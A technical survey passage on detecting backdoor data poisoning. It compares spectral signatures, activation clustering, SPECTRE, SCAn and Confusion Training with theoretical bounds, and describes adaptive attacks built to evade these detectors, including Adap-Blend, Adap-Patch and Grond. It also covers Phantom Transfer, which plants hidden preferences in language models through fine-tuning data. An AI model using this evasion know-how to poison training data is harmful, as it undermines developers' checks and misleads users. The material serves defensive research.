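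For a detector that examines one class at a time, the poison fraction that matters is the one within that class. If an attacker poisons 1% of the training set, or 500 images, and gives them all the same label, they make up roughly a tenth of that class. The next table therefore includes both 1% and 10%. Its figures assume all constants equal 1, so they are order-of-magnitude inferences. The last row is for a wide network, such as a language model with 4,096 coordinates.

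| m | m² | η²m² + m at η = 1% | η²m² + m at η = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4,096 | 64 | 105 |
| 512 | 262,144 | 538 | 3,133 |
| 4,096 | 16.8 million | 5,774 | 171,868 |

With 64 coordinates, 5,000 images are plenty. With 512, they are plenty at a poison fraction of 1% and roughly sufficient at 10%, where the answer depends on unknown constants. The gap between what an efficient method needs and what a method with unlimited computing time needs is widest for wide representations with a lot of poison in one class. With 4,096 coordinates and a poison fraction of 10%, the efficient method needs about 40 times as many examples.

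The theorems are less informative about any particular network than these figures suggest. In the 2017 covariance theorem, the minimum number of queries is 2^Ω(m^(c/3)). If m = 512, c is as large as allowed and the hidden constant is 1, that minimum is less than three. The theorem shows how the difficulty grows as m goes to infinity, but it rules out nothing at 512 coordinates. The positive result is similarly limited, because the method of Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues needs a running time that is a high power of the size of the data to come close to η²m² + m examples. A practical detector might therefore need many more examples than the formula indicates.

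The hard case also requires clean examples that vary unusually little in one direction, and the attacker must add representations that supply exactly the missing variance. The attacker can control these representations only indirectly, because a network computes them. A defender with a set of trusted examples several times larger than m could detect this direction directly, which takes a few hundred images for 64 coordinates and a few thousand for 512.

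These bounds cannot explain why a detector misses poison whose mean or covariance is visibly abnormal. They could explain a failure only if the poison matched the clean data's expected covariance, made up more than about 1/√m of the class, and belonged to a class too small for the fourth moments to reveal it.

### How firm is the evidence?

An SQ lower bound is proved only for SQ algorithms, so it is only evidence about other methods. Researchers have strengthened this evidence by proving similar bounds for other families of algorithms. *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent* (2020) connects the SQ model to low-degree polynomials. *Sum-of-squares lower bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) shows that a powerful family of optimization methods also fails on a covariance problem with a hidden direction. *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian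 Component Analysis* (2025) extends the bounds to tests that compare a polynomial with a threshold.

Extending results about such families to all fast algorithms has become harder to defend. Many researchers relied on a conjecture that, for symmetric problems with some random noise, no fast algorithm succeeds where low-degree polynomials fail. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a version that covers slower algorithms. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) then refuted the standard version. Mao constructed random networks of points and links in which every small set of links looks exactly like independent coin flips. Low-degree polynomials therefore cannot distinguish these networks from purely random ones, but a simple matrix calculation can, in time proportional to the network's size, even after random changes to a small share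 of the links.

*Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) gives a counterexample closer to poisoning, in which the task is to find a subspace among outliers. None of these results gives a faster way to estimate a poisoned covariance, and the best known methods still need nearly as many examples as the lower bounds require. But a low-degree bound alone is no longer a good reason to believe no fast method exists.

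### Weaker attackers and linear models

Several recent results show that the gaps persist even when the attacker is weaker. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas study an attacker who can only delete examples, each with a probability of at most η that may depend on the example's value. With unlimited time and enough data, the defender can estimate the mean as accurately as desired, even if η is above one half. But to reach an error δ well below a small η, an efficient SQ algorithm needs a number of examples that grows as m to a power of about (η/δ)², up to constants and logarithms.

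Regression, which predicts a number from a vector, behaves similarly. Kane (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, considers an attacker who can change the numbers but not the vectors. The clean vectors allow the error to fall to zero as data accumulate, but SQ and low-degree bounds suggest that no polynomial-time method can exploit this. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) finds gaps between unlimited-time and polynomial-time methods even when the attacker chooses the corruption without looking at the data. In all these settings, weakening the attacker helps a defender with unlimited time more than one limited to polynomial time.

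Other work narrows the gap for full-strength attackers. In *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples*, Adil, Błasiok and colleagues (2026) give a regression method that runs in nearly linear time and needs a number of examples proportional to m rather than m². Its error is of order √(ηκ), where κ is the ratio of the vectors' largest variance in any direction to their smallest, and it requires ηκ to be small. They also prove that efficient SQ methods need about m² examples to do substantially better. However, the number of examples their method needs is also proportional to 1/η⁴. For m = 512 and η = 1%, that is about 50 billion examples, so the improvement is only of theoretical interest so far.

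A stronger kind of hardness concerns linear classifiers. According to Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, there is strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can learn them from noisy labels when the inputs may follow any distribution. The hard part is finding a classifier that makes few mistakes, but ordinary training already finds accurate ones for photographs, and a detector that filters representations only has to find suspicious examples.

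Klivans and colleagues also show how much knowing the input distribution helps. They consider an attacker who replaces a fraction η of the examples, both inputs and labels, and classifiers that low-degree polynomials can approximate. Fitting a polynomial directly would fail, because polynomials take huge values far from the center and a single distant example could ruin the fit. Their algorithm therefore filters the training set first. It repeatedly looks for a polynomial whose average over the set is larger than the known distribution allows, and removes the examples that give it extreme values. It then fits its classifier to the remaining examples, which can do little harm.

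The resulting error is at most slightly above 2η, which in general is the best possible guarantee against this attacker. For several standard classes of classifiers, the running time is about the same as when the attacker can change only the labels. Before this work, many theorists believed that protection against altered inputs required much stronger assumptions about the classifiers. But using the filter requires knowing what averages clean inputs would produce, and nobody can write down the distribution of photographs.

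## How do spectral signatures and activation clustering find poisoned examples?

When a network learns a backdoor, its representations of the poisoned examples usually lie apart from those of the clean ones. Practical detectors rely on this separation rather than on a known distribution of clean data. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, letting it learn any backdoor, and then uses the network's representations to look for poisoned examples.

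For the image detectors, which examine one class at a time, η is again the fraction of poisoned examples in the class with the attacker's chosen label.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, adapted the theorists' filter to neural networks. Their method makes a single pass:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect training set.
2. Collect the representations of all examples with one label.
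3. Subtract their average from each.
4. Find the top singular vector, which is the direction in which the centered representations vary most.
5. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.
7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

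The defender has to guess how many images are poisoned, and the method discards clean images along with the poisoned ones. If the guess is 250, the method removes 375 images from each of ten classes, and at least 3,500 of those 3,750 images are clean.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They drew a colored pixel or small shape on images of one class, such as airplanes, and labeled them as another, such as birds. They then added 250 or 500 of these altered images to the 5,000 clean images with the second label. They took the representations from slightly before the last layer, where the method worked best on average.

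The hardest case was an attack with 250 airplanes labeled as birds. The detector missed 57 of them, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining. When attacks used 500 poisoned images, the detector never missed more than seven. In one attack the success rate stayed at 8.3%, but a network trained only on clean data also misclassified 8.0% of those test images in the same way. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%.

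The method also worked on a more varied class. When Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and added images of automobiles with that label, the detector found every poisoned image.

### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method works. Let Δ be the distance between the average clean representation and the average poisoned one, and let σ be the largest standard deviation of either group in any direction. Their lemma requires η to be below one half and

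> Δ² ≥ 6σ²/η.

Some threshold then separates the scores almost completely, with less than a fraction η of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction η of the poisoned examples below it.

When η, the poisoned fraction, is 10%, the poisoned and clean groups must be 7.7σ apart. With 150 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones, η is 2.9% and the required distance is 14.4σ. At that distance, at most 4 of the 150 poisoned images score below the threshold, and at most 145 of the 5,000 clean images score above it.

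The distance grows because rarer poison adds less variance. Along the line between the two averages, the poison adds η(1 − η)Δ² to the variance. For groups 7.7σ apart, that is 5.4σ² at η = 10% but only 1.7σ² at η = 2.9%. Natural variation can reach σ² in any other direction, so at the lower rate the top singular vector may point well away from the poison.

The constant 6 holds for small η, but the proof does not quite support it at η = 10%. Poisoned examples shift the overall average toward themselves, which introduces a factor of 1 − 2η that the printed proof omits. With that factor included, the same argument needs a constant of about 5.5 at η = 2.9% and 7.4 at η = 10%. A version of the lemma for finite training sets uses 10 instead of 6, which raises the distances to 18.5σ at η = 2.9% and 10σ at η = 10%. Tran and colleagues did not try to optimize the constants, and none of this changes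 how the distance grows as η shrinks.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In two of the experiments, 500 poisoned images shifted the average of their class by 6.2 and 7.3 units. Together with the reported singular values, these shifts imply that the clean and poisoned groups were at most about 4σ and 6σ apart, while the lemma requires 8.1σ at this η. The detector worked anyway, probably because the lemma also covers distributions in which extreme examples are much more common than they were in these representations.

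### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) look for two groups instead of one unusual direction. Their method also trains a network on the suspect data and collects the representations of each class. It then reduces each representation to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently. The standard 2-means algorithm then splits the class in two. It assigns each example to the nearer of two centers, moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

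2-means splits every class in two, clean or not, so the defender still has to judge whether a split indicates poison. One sign is an uneven split. A class with 15% poison split 15 to 85, while the most uneven split of a clean class was 30 to 70. Another sign is a high silhouette score. The score measures how much closer examples lie to their own group than to the other, and it was at most 0.11 for clean classes and usually at least 0.15 for poisoned ones.

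The most reliable test takes longer because the defender has to train a new network without the suspect group and then use it to classify that group. The new network mostly gives clean images the label they already had and poisoned images the label of the class they came from.

This test worked where the other two failed. Chen and colleagues poisoned 30% of a class of warning signs with stop signs and speed limit signs. Clustering split the class 29 to 71, about as evenly as some clean classes, and the silhouette score was 0.09 with or without poison. But the new network assigned 99% of the suspect group to a source class.

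On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, activation clustering sorted 99.97% of examples correctly when 10% of each class was poison. It made no mistakes on road signs, where stop signs with a sticky note were labeled "speed limit", or on film reviews, where positive reviews signed "travelerthehorse" were labeled "negative". These tests used large amounts of poison. For road signs, η was 15% or 33%, because Chen and colleagues could not plant a working backdoor with 10% or less.

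They also tried repairing a poisoned network by giving the poisoned digits their correct labels and continuing training on those images alone. This took 14 passes through the relabeled images, compared with 80 passes through the full dataset to train from scratch. The error on a mixture of clean and triggered digits fell from about a third to at most 1.6%.

### Why a network separates the groups

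The same statistics fail on raw pixels. Tran and colleagues could not detect the poison by applying their method directly to the images. When Chen and colleagues clustered raw MNIST images with 10% poison, they sorted only 58.6% correctly, which is worse than calling every image clean. With 33% poison, they sorted 90.8% correctly. Altering one pixel changes at most 3 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, a much smaller difference than that between images of two different birds.

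Training amplifies this small difference. Suppose the attacker adds a pixel to pictures of trucks and labels them "deer". Everything else in the picture indicates a truck, so the network can fit the label only by giving the pixel more weight than all the other evidence combined. The poisoned images then share a strong signal that real deer images lack.

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes a complementary explanation. The network may learn the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to how it recognizes deer, so it need not represent the two kinds of image alike.

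Chen and colleagues point instead to what remains of the original image. A poisoned truck still looks like a truck, and the network must distinguish trucks from deer to classify clean images correctly. The researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and added poisoned 4s, 5s and 6s to it. The activations for the poisoned digits were close to those for genuine 4s, 5s and 6s. The activations for 7s, 8s and 9s were much less distinct from one another, presumably because training never required the network to tell those digits apart.

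Networks that process text can show the same pattern. *DUP* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors from language models, found clean and poisoned text heavily mixed in an early layer but in distinct clusters in a deeper one. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested detectors that use a language model's internal representations. Once the model had thoroughly learned a simple trigger, these detectors ranked a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one more than 94% of the time.

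Both defenses assume that poisoned and clean examples of a class form separate groups in representation space, while an unpoisoned class forms only one. Qi and colleagues call this the latent separability assumption, and they confirmed it for a range of existing attacks. But none of the explanations proves that the groups must separate. To fit the attacker's labels, a network only has to place the poisoned images on the deer side of its decision boundary, and it could do that without separating them from the clean deer images. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way around their defense in 2018, but later attackers found several.

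### SPECTRE

Even when the groups do separate, spectral signatures can score examples along the wrong direction. Suppose the clean representations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and 2% poison lies 8 units away along the second. The poison raises the variance in the second direction from 1 to about 2.25, but the variance in the first is 100, so the detector scores examples along the first and misses the poison.

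*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) solves this by whitening, which rescales the data so that clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. The second direction in the example then has the largest variance. Whitening requires the covariance of the clean examples, which SPECTRE gets from one of the theorists' robust estimators.

The representations had 4,096 coordinates, and that estimator needs far more examples than the 5,000 clean images in each class. SPECTRE therefore first keeps only the k directions in which the data vary most. If k is too small, it may discard the direction that contains the poison, and if k is too large, the covariance estimate breaks down. Hayase and colleagues found that no fixed k worked for every attack. With k = 20, the method removed 76.5% of the poison on average but none in the worst case. SPECTRE instead tries many values of k and picks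 the one that makes the removed examples stand out most. This raised the average to 98.2% and the worst case to 87.1%.

After whitening, each example with representation h gets the score

> hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ − I)/(‖Σ‖ − 1)).

Here Σ is the covariance of all the whitened data, ‖Σ‖ is the data's largest variance in any direction, I is the identity matrix, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. With α = 0, the score measures distance from the center in all k directions equally. As α grows, the score depends increasingly on the direction of largest variance alone. Either extreme can miss many poisoned images. Against one attack with 500 poisoned images, scoring by that direction alone missed 118 and scoring by overall distance missed 3, while α = 4 missed none. Against a weaker attack with 62 poisoned images, scoring by overall distance missed 22, while the other two methods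 each missed 5.

Hayase and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 and gave each one the expected number of poisoned images as input. The table gives attack success rates after retraining. In the three-pixel attack, each poisoned training image carries one of three pixels, which spreads the poison over several directions. The test images carry all three pixels.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defense | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
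|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Periodic pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |

As the lemma suggests, spectral signatures failed when the poison became rarer. With 125 poisoned images, the defense did more harm than good because it removed clean images and left the poison in place. The clustering column is less informative about activation clustering, because Hayase and colleagues removed a fixed number of random images from one of the two groups, whereas Chen and colleagues judge a whole group at once.

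Robust estimation accounts for much of SPECTRE's advantage. In the three-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE found none without whitening, 37 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance, and 123 when it used a robust estimate of the covariance. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* later proved, in a simplified setting, that a defense built on SPECTRE prevents a network from learning a backdoor.

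### SCAn

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE each analyze each class separately. SCAn, the detector Tang, Wang and colleagues present in *Demon in the Variant* (2021), uses the other classes for comparison. It treats each representation as the sum of an identity, which is the same for every image in a class, and a variation, such as pose or lighting. It assumes that the variation follows the same distribution in every class.

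SCAn estimates this distribution from a small set of clean images. It then fits each class both as one group with a single identity and as two groups with different identities but the same variation. A poisoned class should fit much better as two groups. Every class fits slightly better that way, so SCAn flags only those whose improvement is far above the median across classes. This comparison works only if most classes are clean.

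SCAn had little room to improve on activation clustering against ordinary attacks. Across 1,376 networks trained on poisoned traffic signs and 320 trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, both methods could catch 95% of the poisoned classes without a false alarm. Tang and colleagues designed SCAn mainly for triggers that work only on images from chosen classes, which make poisoned representations harder to distinguish from clean ones. SCAn needs some clean images, but in one test a clean set 0.3% the size of the dataset was enough, and in another SCAn still worked when 17% of the supposedly clean images were poisoned.

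### Spectral signatures on code models

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested spectral signatures on models that summarize computer code. The backdoor made the model describe any function containing the trigger as safely loaded from disk. The trigger was a fixed piece of code, code generated at random from a grammar, or changes tailored to each function. A summarization dataset has no classes, so η here is the poisoned share of the whole training set. Without a defense, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even at η = 1%.

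Earlier work on code models usually scored examples along the top 10 singular vectors and removed 1.5 times as many examples as were expected to be poisoned. Le and colleagues compared this setting with 28 others, varying the number of vectors, the number of examples removed, and the model that supplied the representations. At η = 1%, the usual setting stopped all three attacks. The table shows attack success rates for larger η.

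| Trigger | η = 5%, usual setting | η = 5%, best setting | η = 10%, usual setting | η = 10%, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 98% | 28% | 100% | 42% |
| Grammar-based | 100% | 4% | 100% | 99% |
| Tailored | 0% | 0% | 39% | 14% |

Le and colleagues judge the usual setting suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios, though the attack success rate differs in only five. They found the best settings by measuring each attack's success, which a defender cannot do without knowing the trigger.

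The number of singular vectors mattered most when poison was rare. At η = 1%, attacks succeeded 98% of the time on average when the detector used one to three vectors, but 11% when it used ten or more. This fits the lemma, since rare poison adds too little variance to dominate the top direction but may still be visible in a lower one. At η = 5% and 10%, the detector did slightly better on average with fewer vectors, but the differences were well within the margin of error.

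Researchers often judge a detector by its recall, the share of poisoned examples it removes. Le and colleagues found that recall correlated only weakly with protection against the attack (0.31, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking). The share of the remaining data that was clean correlated much more strongly, at 0.76. If η was 10%, a detector that removes 90% of the poison leaves about 1% of the remaining data poisoned, and 1% was enough for every attack to succeed without a defense.

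Le and colleagues also tried Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, at η = 1%. Using 50 singular vectors instead of 10 cut the success rate of the grammar-based trigger from 100% to 50% and that of the tailored trigger from 25% to 12.5%. The fixed trigger succeeded every time with either setting.

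## Why did later attacks defeat these detectors?

Later attackers designed poison that lacks the differences these detectors measure. An early example is TaCT, whose trigger works only on images from chosen classes, so the network cannot rely on the trigger alone. Qi and colleagues tested TaCT on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images. After filtering with spectral signatures and retraining, the attack still succeeded 96.4% of the time. With activation clustering, it succeeded 65.2% of the time. SCAn and SPECTRE removed all the poison. TaCT had made poisoned and clean representations harder to tell apart, but a better analysis could still separate them.

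### Attacks on latent separability

Qi and colleagues then suppressed the separation itself by altering only the data. Earlier attacks that did this had required control of the victim's training.

Two adaptive attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, counter the strong trigger signal and the separate shortcut that researchers think cause latent separability. The trigger in Adap-Blend is a faint picture laid over the whole image, and the trigger in Adap-Patch is a set of small patches. The network can fit the poisoned images only by combining the trigger with their ordinary content, so their representations end up among those of clean images.

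The main test used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-20, a small network with about 270,000 parameters and representations of 64 numbers. Each attack placed 150 mislabeled images in one class. BadNets is a standard attack that uses a small patch as its trigger. Each cell in the table gives the share of poison the detector removed, followed by the attack success rate after retraining.

| | BadNets | Adap-Blend | Adap-Patch |
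|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | – / 99.9% | – / 76.5% | – / 97.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 98.0% / 1.3% | 13.3% / 62.0% | 10.0% / 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 100% / 1.1% | 0% / 76.0% | 0% / 97.5% |
| SCAn | 99.1% / 1.0% | 0% / 78.2% | 0% / 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 100% / 0.8% | 6.9% / 69.0% | 0% / 94.8% |

Qi and colleagues ran each detector on networks trained with and without random flips and crops of the images, and reported each detector's better result, which favored the defenders.

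They also computed silhouette scores using the true split between poisoned and clean images. The scores were between 0.26 and 0.47 for six ordinary attacks, but only 0.11 for Adap-Blend and 0.09 for Adap-Patch.

Some detectors had trouble even without an adaptive attacker. Activation clustering removed none of the poison in two of the six ordinary attacks, and SCAn removed none in one. Only SPECTRE stopped all six. On GTSRB, a set of traffic sign photographs, SPECTRE missed all the poison in three of four ordinary attacks, so the adaptive design isn't needed to explain its failure against the adaptive attacks there. The clearest evidence that the adaptive design mattered comes from CIFAR-10 and from Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. On Imagenette, SPECTRE removed all the poison from two ordinary attacks and none from the two adaptive ones.

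Hiding the poison made the attack succeed less often. Without a defense, Adap-Blend succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for its ordinary version. When Qi and colleagues strengthened the concealment further, the rate fell as low as 56.5%. The attacker also altered more images than the 150 mislabeled ones, 300 in total for Adap-Blend and 450 for Adap-Patch, so η was actually 0.6% and 0.9%. The extra altered images do not explain why the detectors failed, because SPECTRE still removed at least 98.7% of the poison when five of the ordinary attacks used 300 mislabeled images.

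The adaptive attacks became much easier to detect as the number of mislabeled images grew toward 1,000. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the trigger becoming so common that the network learns a strong signal for it anyway. But even with only 50 images, SPECTRE removed 84% of the poison from the ordinary version of Adap-Blend.

### Was the poison hard to find?

These detectors failed even though the data contained enough information to find the poisoned images. Each of the 150 images has the wrong label, so someone who looked through the class would notice trucks and frogs labeled as airplanes, even without seeing the trigger.

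A lack of computing time is also a poor explanation. Neither attack relies on a hard computational problem to conceal its poison, since the poison consists of lightly edited photographs with changed labels. The covariance lower bounds do not apply at this scale either. The mislabeled images make up a fraction η = 2.9% of their class, which is below 1/√m for both m = 64 and m = 512 coordinates. An efficient method needs an estimated η²m² + m examples, or about 67 for 64 coordinates and 730 for 512, and the class has more than 5,000.

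Qi and colleagues measured how much separation remained between poisoned and clean representations by using the true labels to fit a support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that best divides two groups. They still found a difference, though a much smaller one than for ordinary attacks. Their measurement can overstate the separation because they used the same points to fit the boundary and to measure the gap. With 150 points in one group, 5,000 in the other and 64 coordinates, a fitted boundary can separate the groups by about two thirds of a standard deviation even if both have the same distribution.

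Better evidence comes from other detectors that find the same kind of poison. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) presents a detector that uses the gradients of a network's activations. The detector found 89.3% of the Adap-Blend poison in one setting and 99.96% in another, and flagged at most 0.33% of the clean images. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) reports good results against Adap-Blend at η = 0.3% with a method that needs no trusted clean images.

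*SCR* reconstructs each suspect representation as a mixture of representations of clean images from the same class, then looks for a direction that many of the reconstruction errors share. With 30 clean images per class, it found 98.6% of the Adap-Blend poison at η = 1%.

These methods all run in a reasonable amount of time, so the poison was detectable in practice. The four original detectors failed because they measured the wrong thing.

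### Changing how the defender trains

The original detectors all examine a network that the defender trained in the usual way, so the attacker can predict what it will learn. Some of the same researchers proposed using the defender's control over training instead. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, introduced Confusion Training, which deliberately damages what the network knows about ordinary images:

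1. Train a network on the suspect data as usual.
2. Continue training on the suspect data, mixed with trusted clean images that carry random wrong labels. Give the wrong labels more weight, and redraw them at every step so that the network cannot memorize them.
3. Discard the suspect images that the network now fits worst, and repeat the second step on the rest.
4. Flag the images whose labels the final network still predicts, in classes that appear to contain two groups.

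The wrong labels destroy the link between, for example, a truck's shape and the label "truck", but not the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, because the trusted images contain no trigger. The final network therefore misclassifies most clean images but still gives poisoned ones the attacker's label.

Confusion Training replaces latent separability with the weaker assumption that a network can still fit the poison after it can no longer do the ordinary task. Qi and colleagues tested it against 14 kinds of attack, using 2,000 trusted images for CIFAR-10 by default. The table shows its results against the two adaptive attacks, this time with ResNet-18, which has 11 million parameters.

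| Dataset and attack | Poison removed | Clean images removed | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend | 96.2% | 3.5% | 84.8% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch | 96.0% | 2.8% | 100% | 1.4% |
| GTSRB, Adap-Blend | 98.3% | 1.6% | 93.9% | 0.3% |
| GTSRB, Adap-Patch | 94.2% | 2.6% | 53.4% | 0.2% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on ordinary images fell by only about one percentage point. With 250 trusted images instead of 2,000, the method removed 92.7% of the Adap-Blend poison and 84.3% of the Adap-Patch poison. Both attacks still failed, but the method also discarded about a fifth of the clean images.

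Other detectors in the same comparison also help test the hardness explanation. One examines only the frequency content of the pixels and doesn't use a poisoned network. On CIFAR-10, it found 78.0% of the Adap-Blend poison and 65.3% of the Adap-Patch poison, while flagging about 1% of the clean images.

SPECTRE also did better with the larger network on CIFAR-10. It removed 90.2% and 77.8% of the poison, up from 6.9% and 0% in the earlier tests, and both attacks then failed. Qi and colleagues observed much stronger latent separation for Adap-Blend in ResNet-18 than in ResNet-20. However, SPECTRE also discarded about 2% of the clean images, up from 0.5%, so part of the improvement may come from removing more images. Spectral signatures, which removed about the same number of images in both tests, found more of the Adap-Blend poison with the larger network (51.6%, up from 13.3%) but less of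 the Adap-Patch poison (1.1%, down from 10.0%). On GTSRB, SPECTRE again found none of the poison. Changing the network can therefore expose poison that was hidden before, but it doesn't do so reliably.

Changing the training method can have a similar effect. *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2024) trained the defender's network so that small changes to its parameters have little effect. This raised the share of poisoned samples that activation clustering found by an average of 34 percentage points across the attacks tested.

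Confusion Training often failed with two of the four network designs that Qi and colleagues tried, which they attribute to those networks being harder to train. They also tested attacks that challenge its assumption more directly. In one, the trigger changes each class to the next, so the attacker's label depends on the ordinary content of the picture. Confusion Training detected 86.6% of that poison. It detected 83.6% when the trigger was a rotation of the image, which adds no foreign pattern. Both attacks succeeded less than 8% of the time after retraining. Qi and colleagues stress that the defense has no certified guarantee and that stronger adaptive attacks may defeat it.

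*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes a later attack, Grond, whose backdoor relies on features that Confusion Training destroys along with the ordinary ones. In that study, Confusion Training still detected BadNets and Adap-Patch, but it could not detect Grond's poison when η was below 5%. Evading the detector matters only if the same images also plant a backdoor in a network that the defender trains, and detection rates alone do not show whether they do.

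The method's results against Adap-Blend have not always held up either. *SCR* reports that Confusion Training found none of the Adap-Blend poison on CIFAR-10 at η = 1%, although it did far better elsewhere in the same comparison. SPECTRE found 83.4% in the same test, but it was given the target class and the number of poisoned images. Confusion Training's last step may explain its failure, because the method misses all the poison if it misidentifies the class that contains it.

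### A regime in which curvature reveals nothing

The successes of newer detectors do not rule out a deeper limit on detection. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) describes conditions under which poison is effective but leaves almost no trace in one measurement of the trained model.

The analysis uses kernel ridge regression, which serves as a mathematical model of very wide neural networks. The predictor adds up contributions from all training examples, each weighted by its similarity to the input. Granziol assumes that q poisoned examples are so alike that they effectively sit at a single point ζ. He also assumes that at the triggered input x₀ they dominate the change in both the predictor's output and its slope. The poison then shifts the output by

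> Δf = k(x₀, ζ) · y · q / (nλ + k(ζ, ζ) · q),

where k is the similarity between two points, y is the attacker's label, n is the number of training examples and λ is the strength of the regularization. For a similarity that falls off like a bell curve with width ℓ, the squared slope of the output at x₀ is

> (r²/ℓ⁴) · (Δf)²,

where r is the distance between x₀ and ζ. Granziol uses the squared slope as a measure of input curvature, meaning how sharply the model's loss bends as the input changes.

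The poison in effect adds a smooth hill to the predictor's output, and the triggered input lies near the top, where the slope is almost zero. Suppose y is 1, q is 150 and nλ is 50. If the triggered input is at distance ℓ from the poison, the output shifts by 0.45 and the squared slope is 0.21/ℓ². At a tenth of that distance, the shift grows to 0.75 but the squared slope falls to 0.006/ℓ². A linear predictor has no such flat region, so a stronger attack on a linear model also leaves a larger trace.

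The result is narrower than the claim that such attacks are "provably spectrally undetectable". The squared slope is one of two terms in the curvature of the loss. The second term depends on how far the output is from the label, and it does not vanish at the top of a hill, where the slope does. In the example with the shorter distance, measured against the attacker's label, the second term is about 0.19/ℓ², some 30 times the slope term. The total curvature is therefore not close to zero, although the second term would not help identify the trigger because it is nearly the same in every direction.

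In Granziol's analysis, "spectral" refers to the curvature of a trained model's loss as its input changes. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE instead analyze how the representations of training examples vary, and the theorem sets no limit on that variation. Granziol's measurements suggest that triggered and clean images still differ in their representations. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, triggered images from every other class moved close to the average of the target class, but they were more tightly packed than clean images of their original classes. A detector could look for such a compact group.

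Experiments with deep networks support part of the theory. As Granziol increased the amount of poison, attacks began to succeed before the trigger became visible in the direction of greatest curvature. A defender who relies on that signal would miss the attacks that succeed with less poison.

Granziol also proposes a defense, which penalizes a network for responding steeply to changes in its input. In one test at η = 2%, a stronger penalty cut the attack success rate from 82.1% to 6.6%, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Training five times as long restored most of the accuracy but raised the attack success rate to 70.7%. He concludes that no defense can eliminate poisoning without giving up some ability to fit data. But his proof covers only this kind of penalty, and a defense that removes the poison before training may not have to give up that ability.

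### Phantom Transfer

The detectors above look for unusual individual examples, so they can fail when the harmful signal is spread thinly over a whole dataset. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned fine-tuning data so that language models came to prefer a chosen person, country or religion. The examples look like ordinary short answers to everyday requests, and none openly refers to the target. The attack worked on models from several developers, including GPT-4.1, and survived 11 data-level defenses, one of which was a control that removed a random 10% of the examples.

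Some of these defenses had help that no real defender would have. One was a language model that was told the target and how the attack worked, but it flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. Another rewrote every answer, which sometimes had a large effect, though Draganov and colleagues call it marginal. For one target, GPT-4.1 Mini named it as its favorite on 24% of questions after rewriting, down from 78%.

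Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE made little difference. GPT-4.1 Mini named the four targets 66%, 78%, 59% and 36% of the time with the random control, and 56%, 82%, 57% and 36% of the time with SPECTRE.

This was not a fair test of those three detectors. They look for a poisoned minority among clean examples, but every example in these datasets was poisoned, so removing some would still leave a fully poisoned dataset. The representations also came from a general-purpose text model that had not been trained on the poisoned data, and the image detectors rely on that training to amplify the trigger.

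The attack's need for a large share of poisoned data also limits the threat. Draganov and colleagues found that success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number, whereas Souly and colleagues found the opposite for their backdoors. A company that supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset could carry out this attack, but someone who edits a few web pages could not. In a version with a trigger, where the model shows the preference only when the user mentions a related subject, half the dataset was poisoned.

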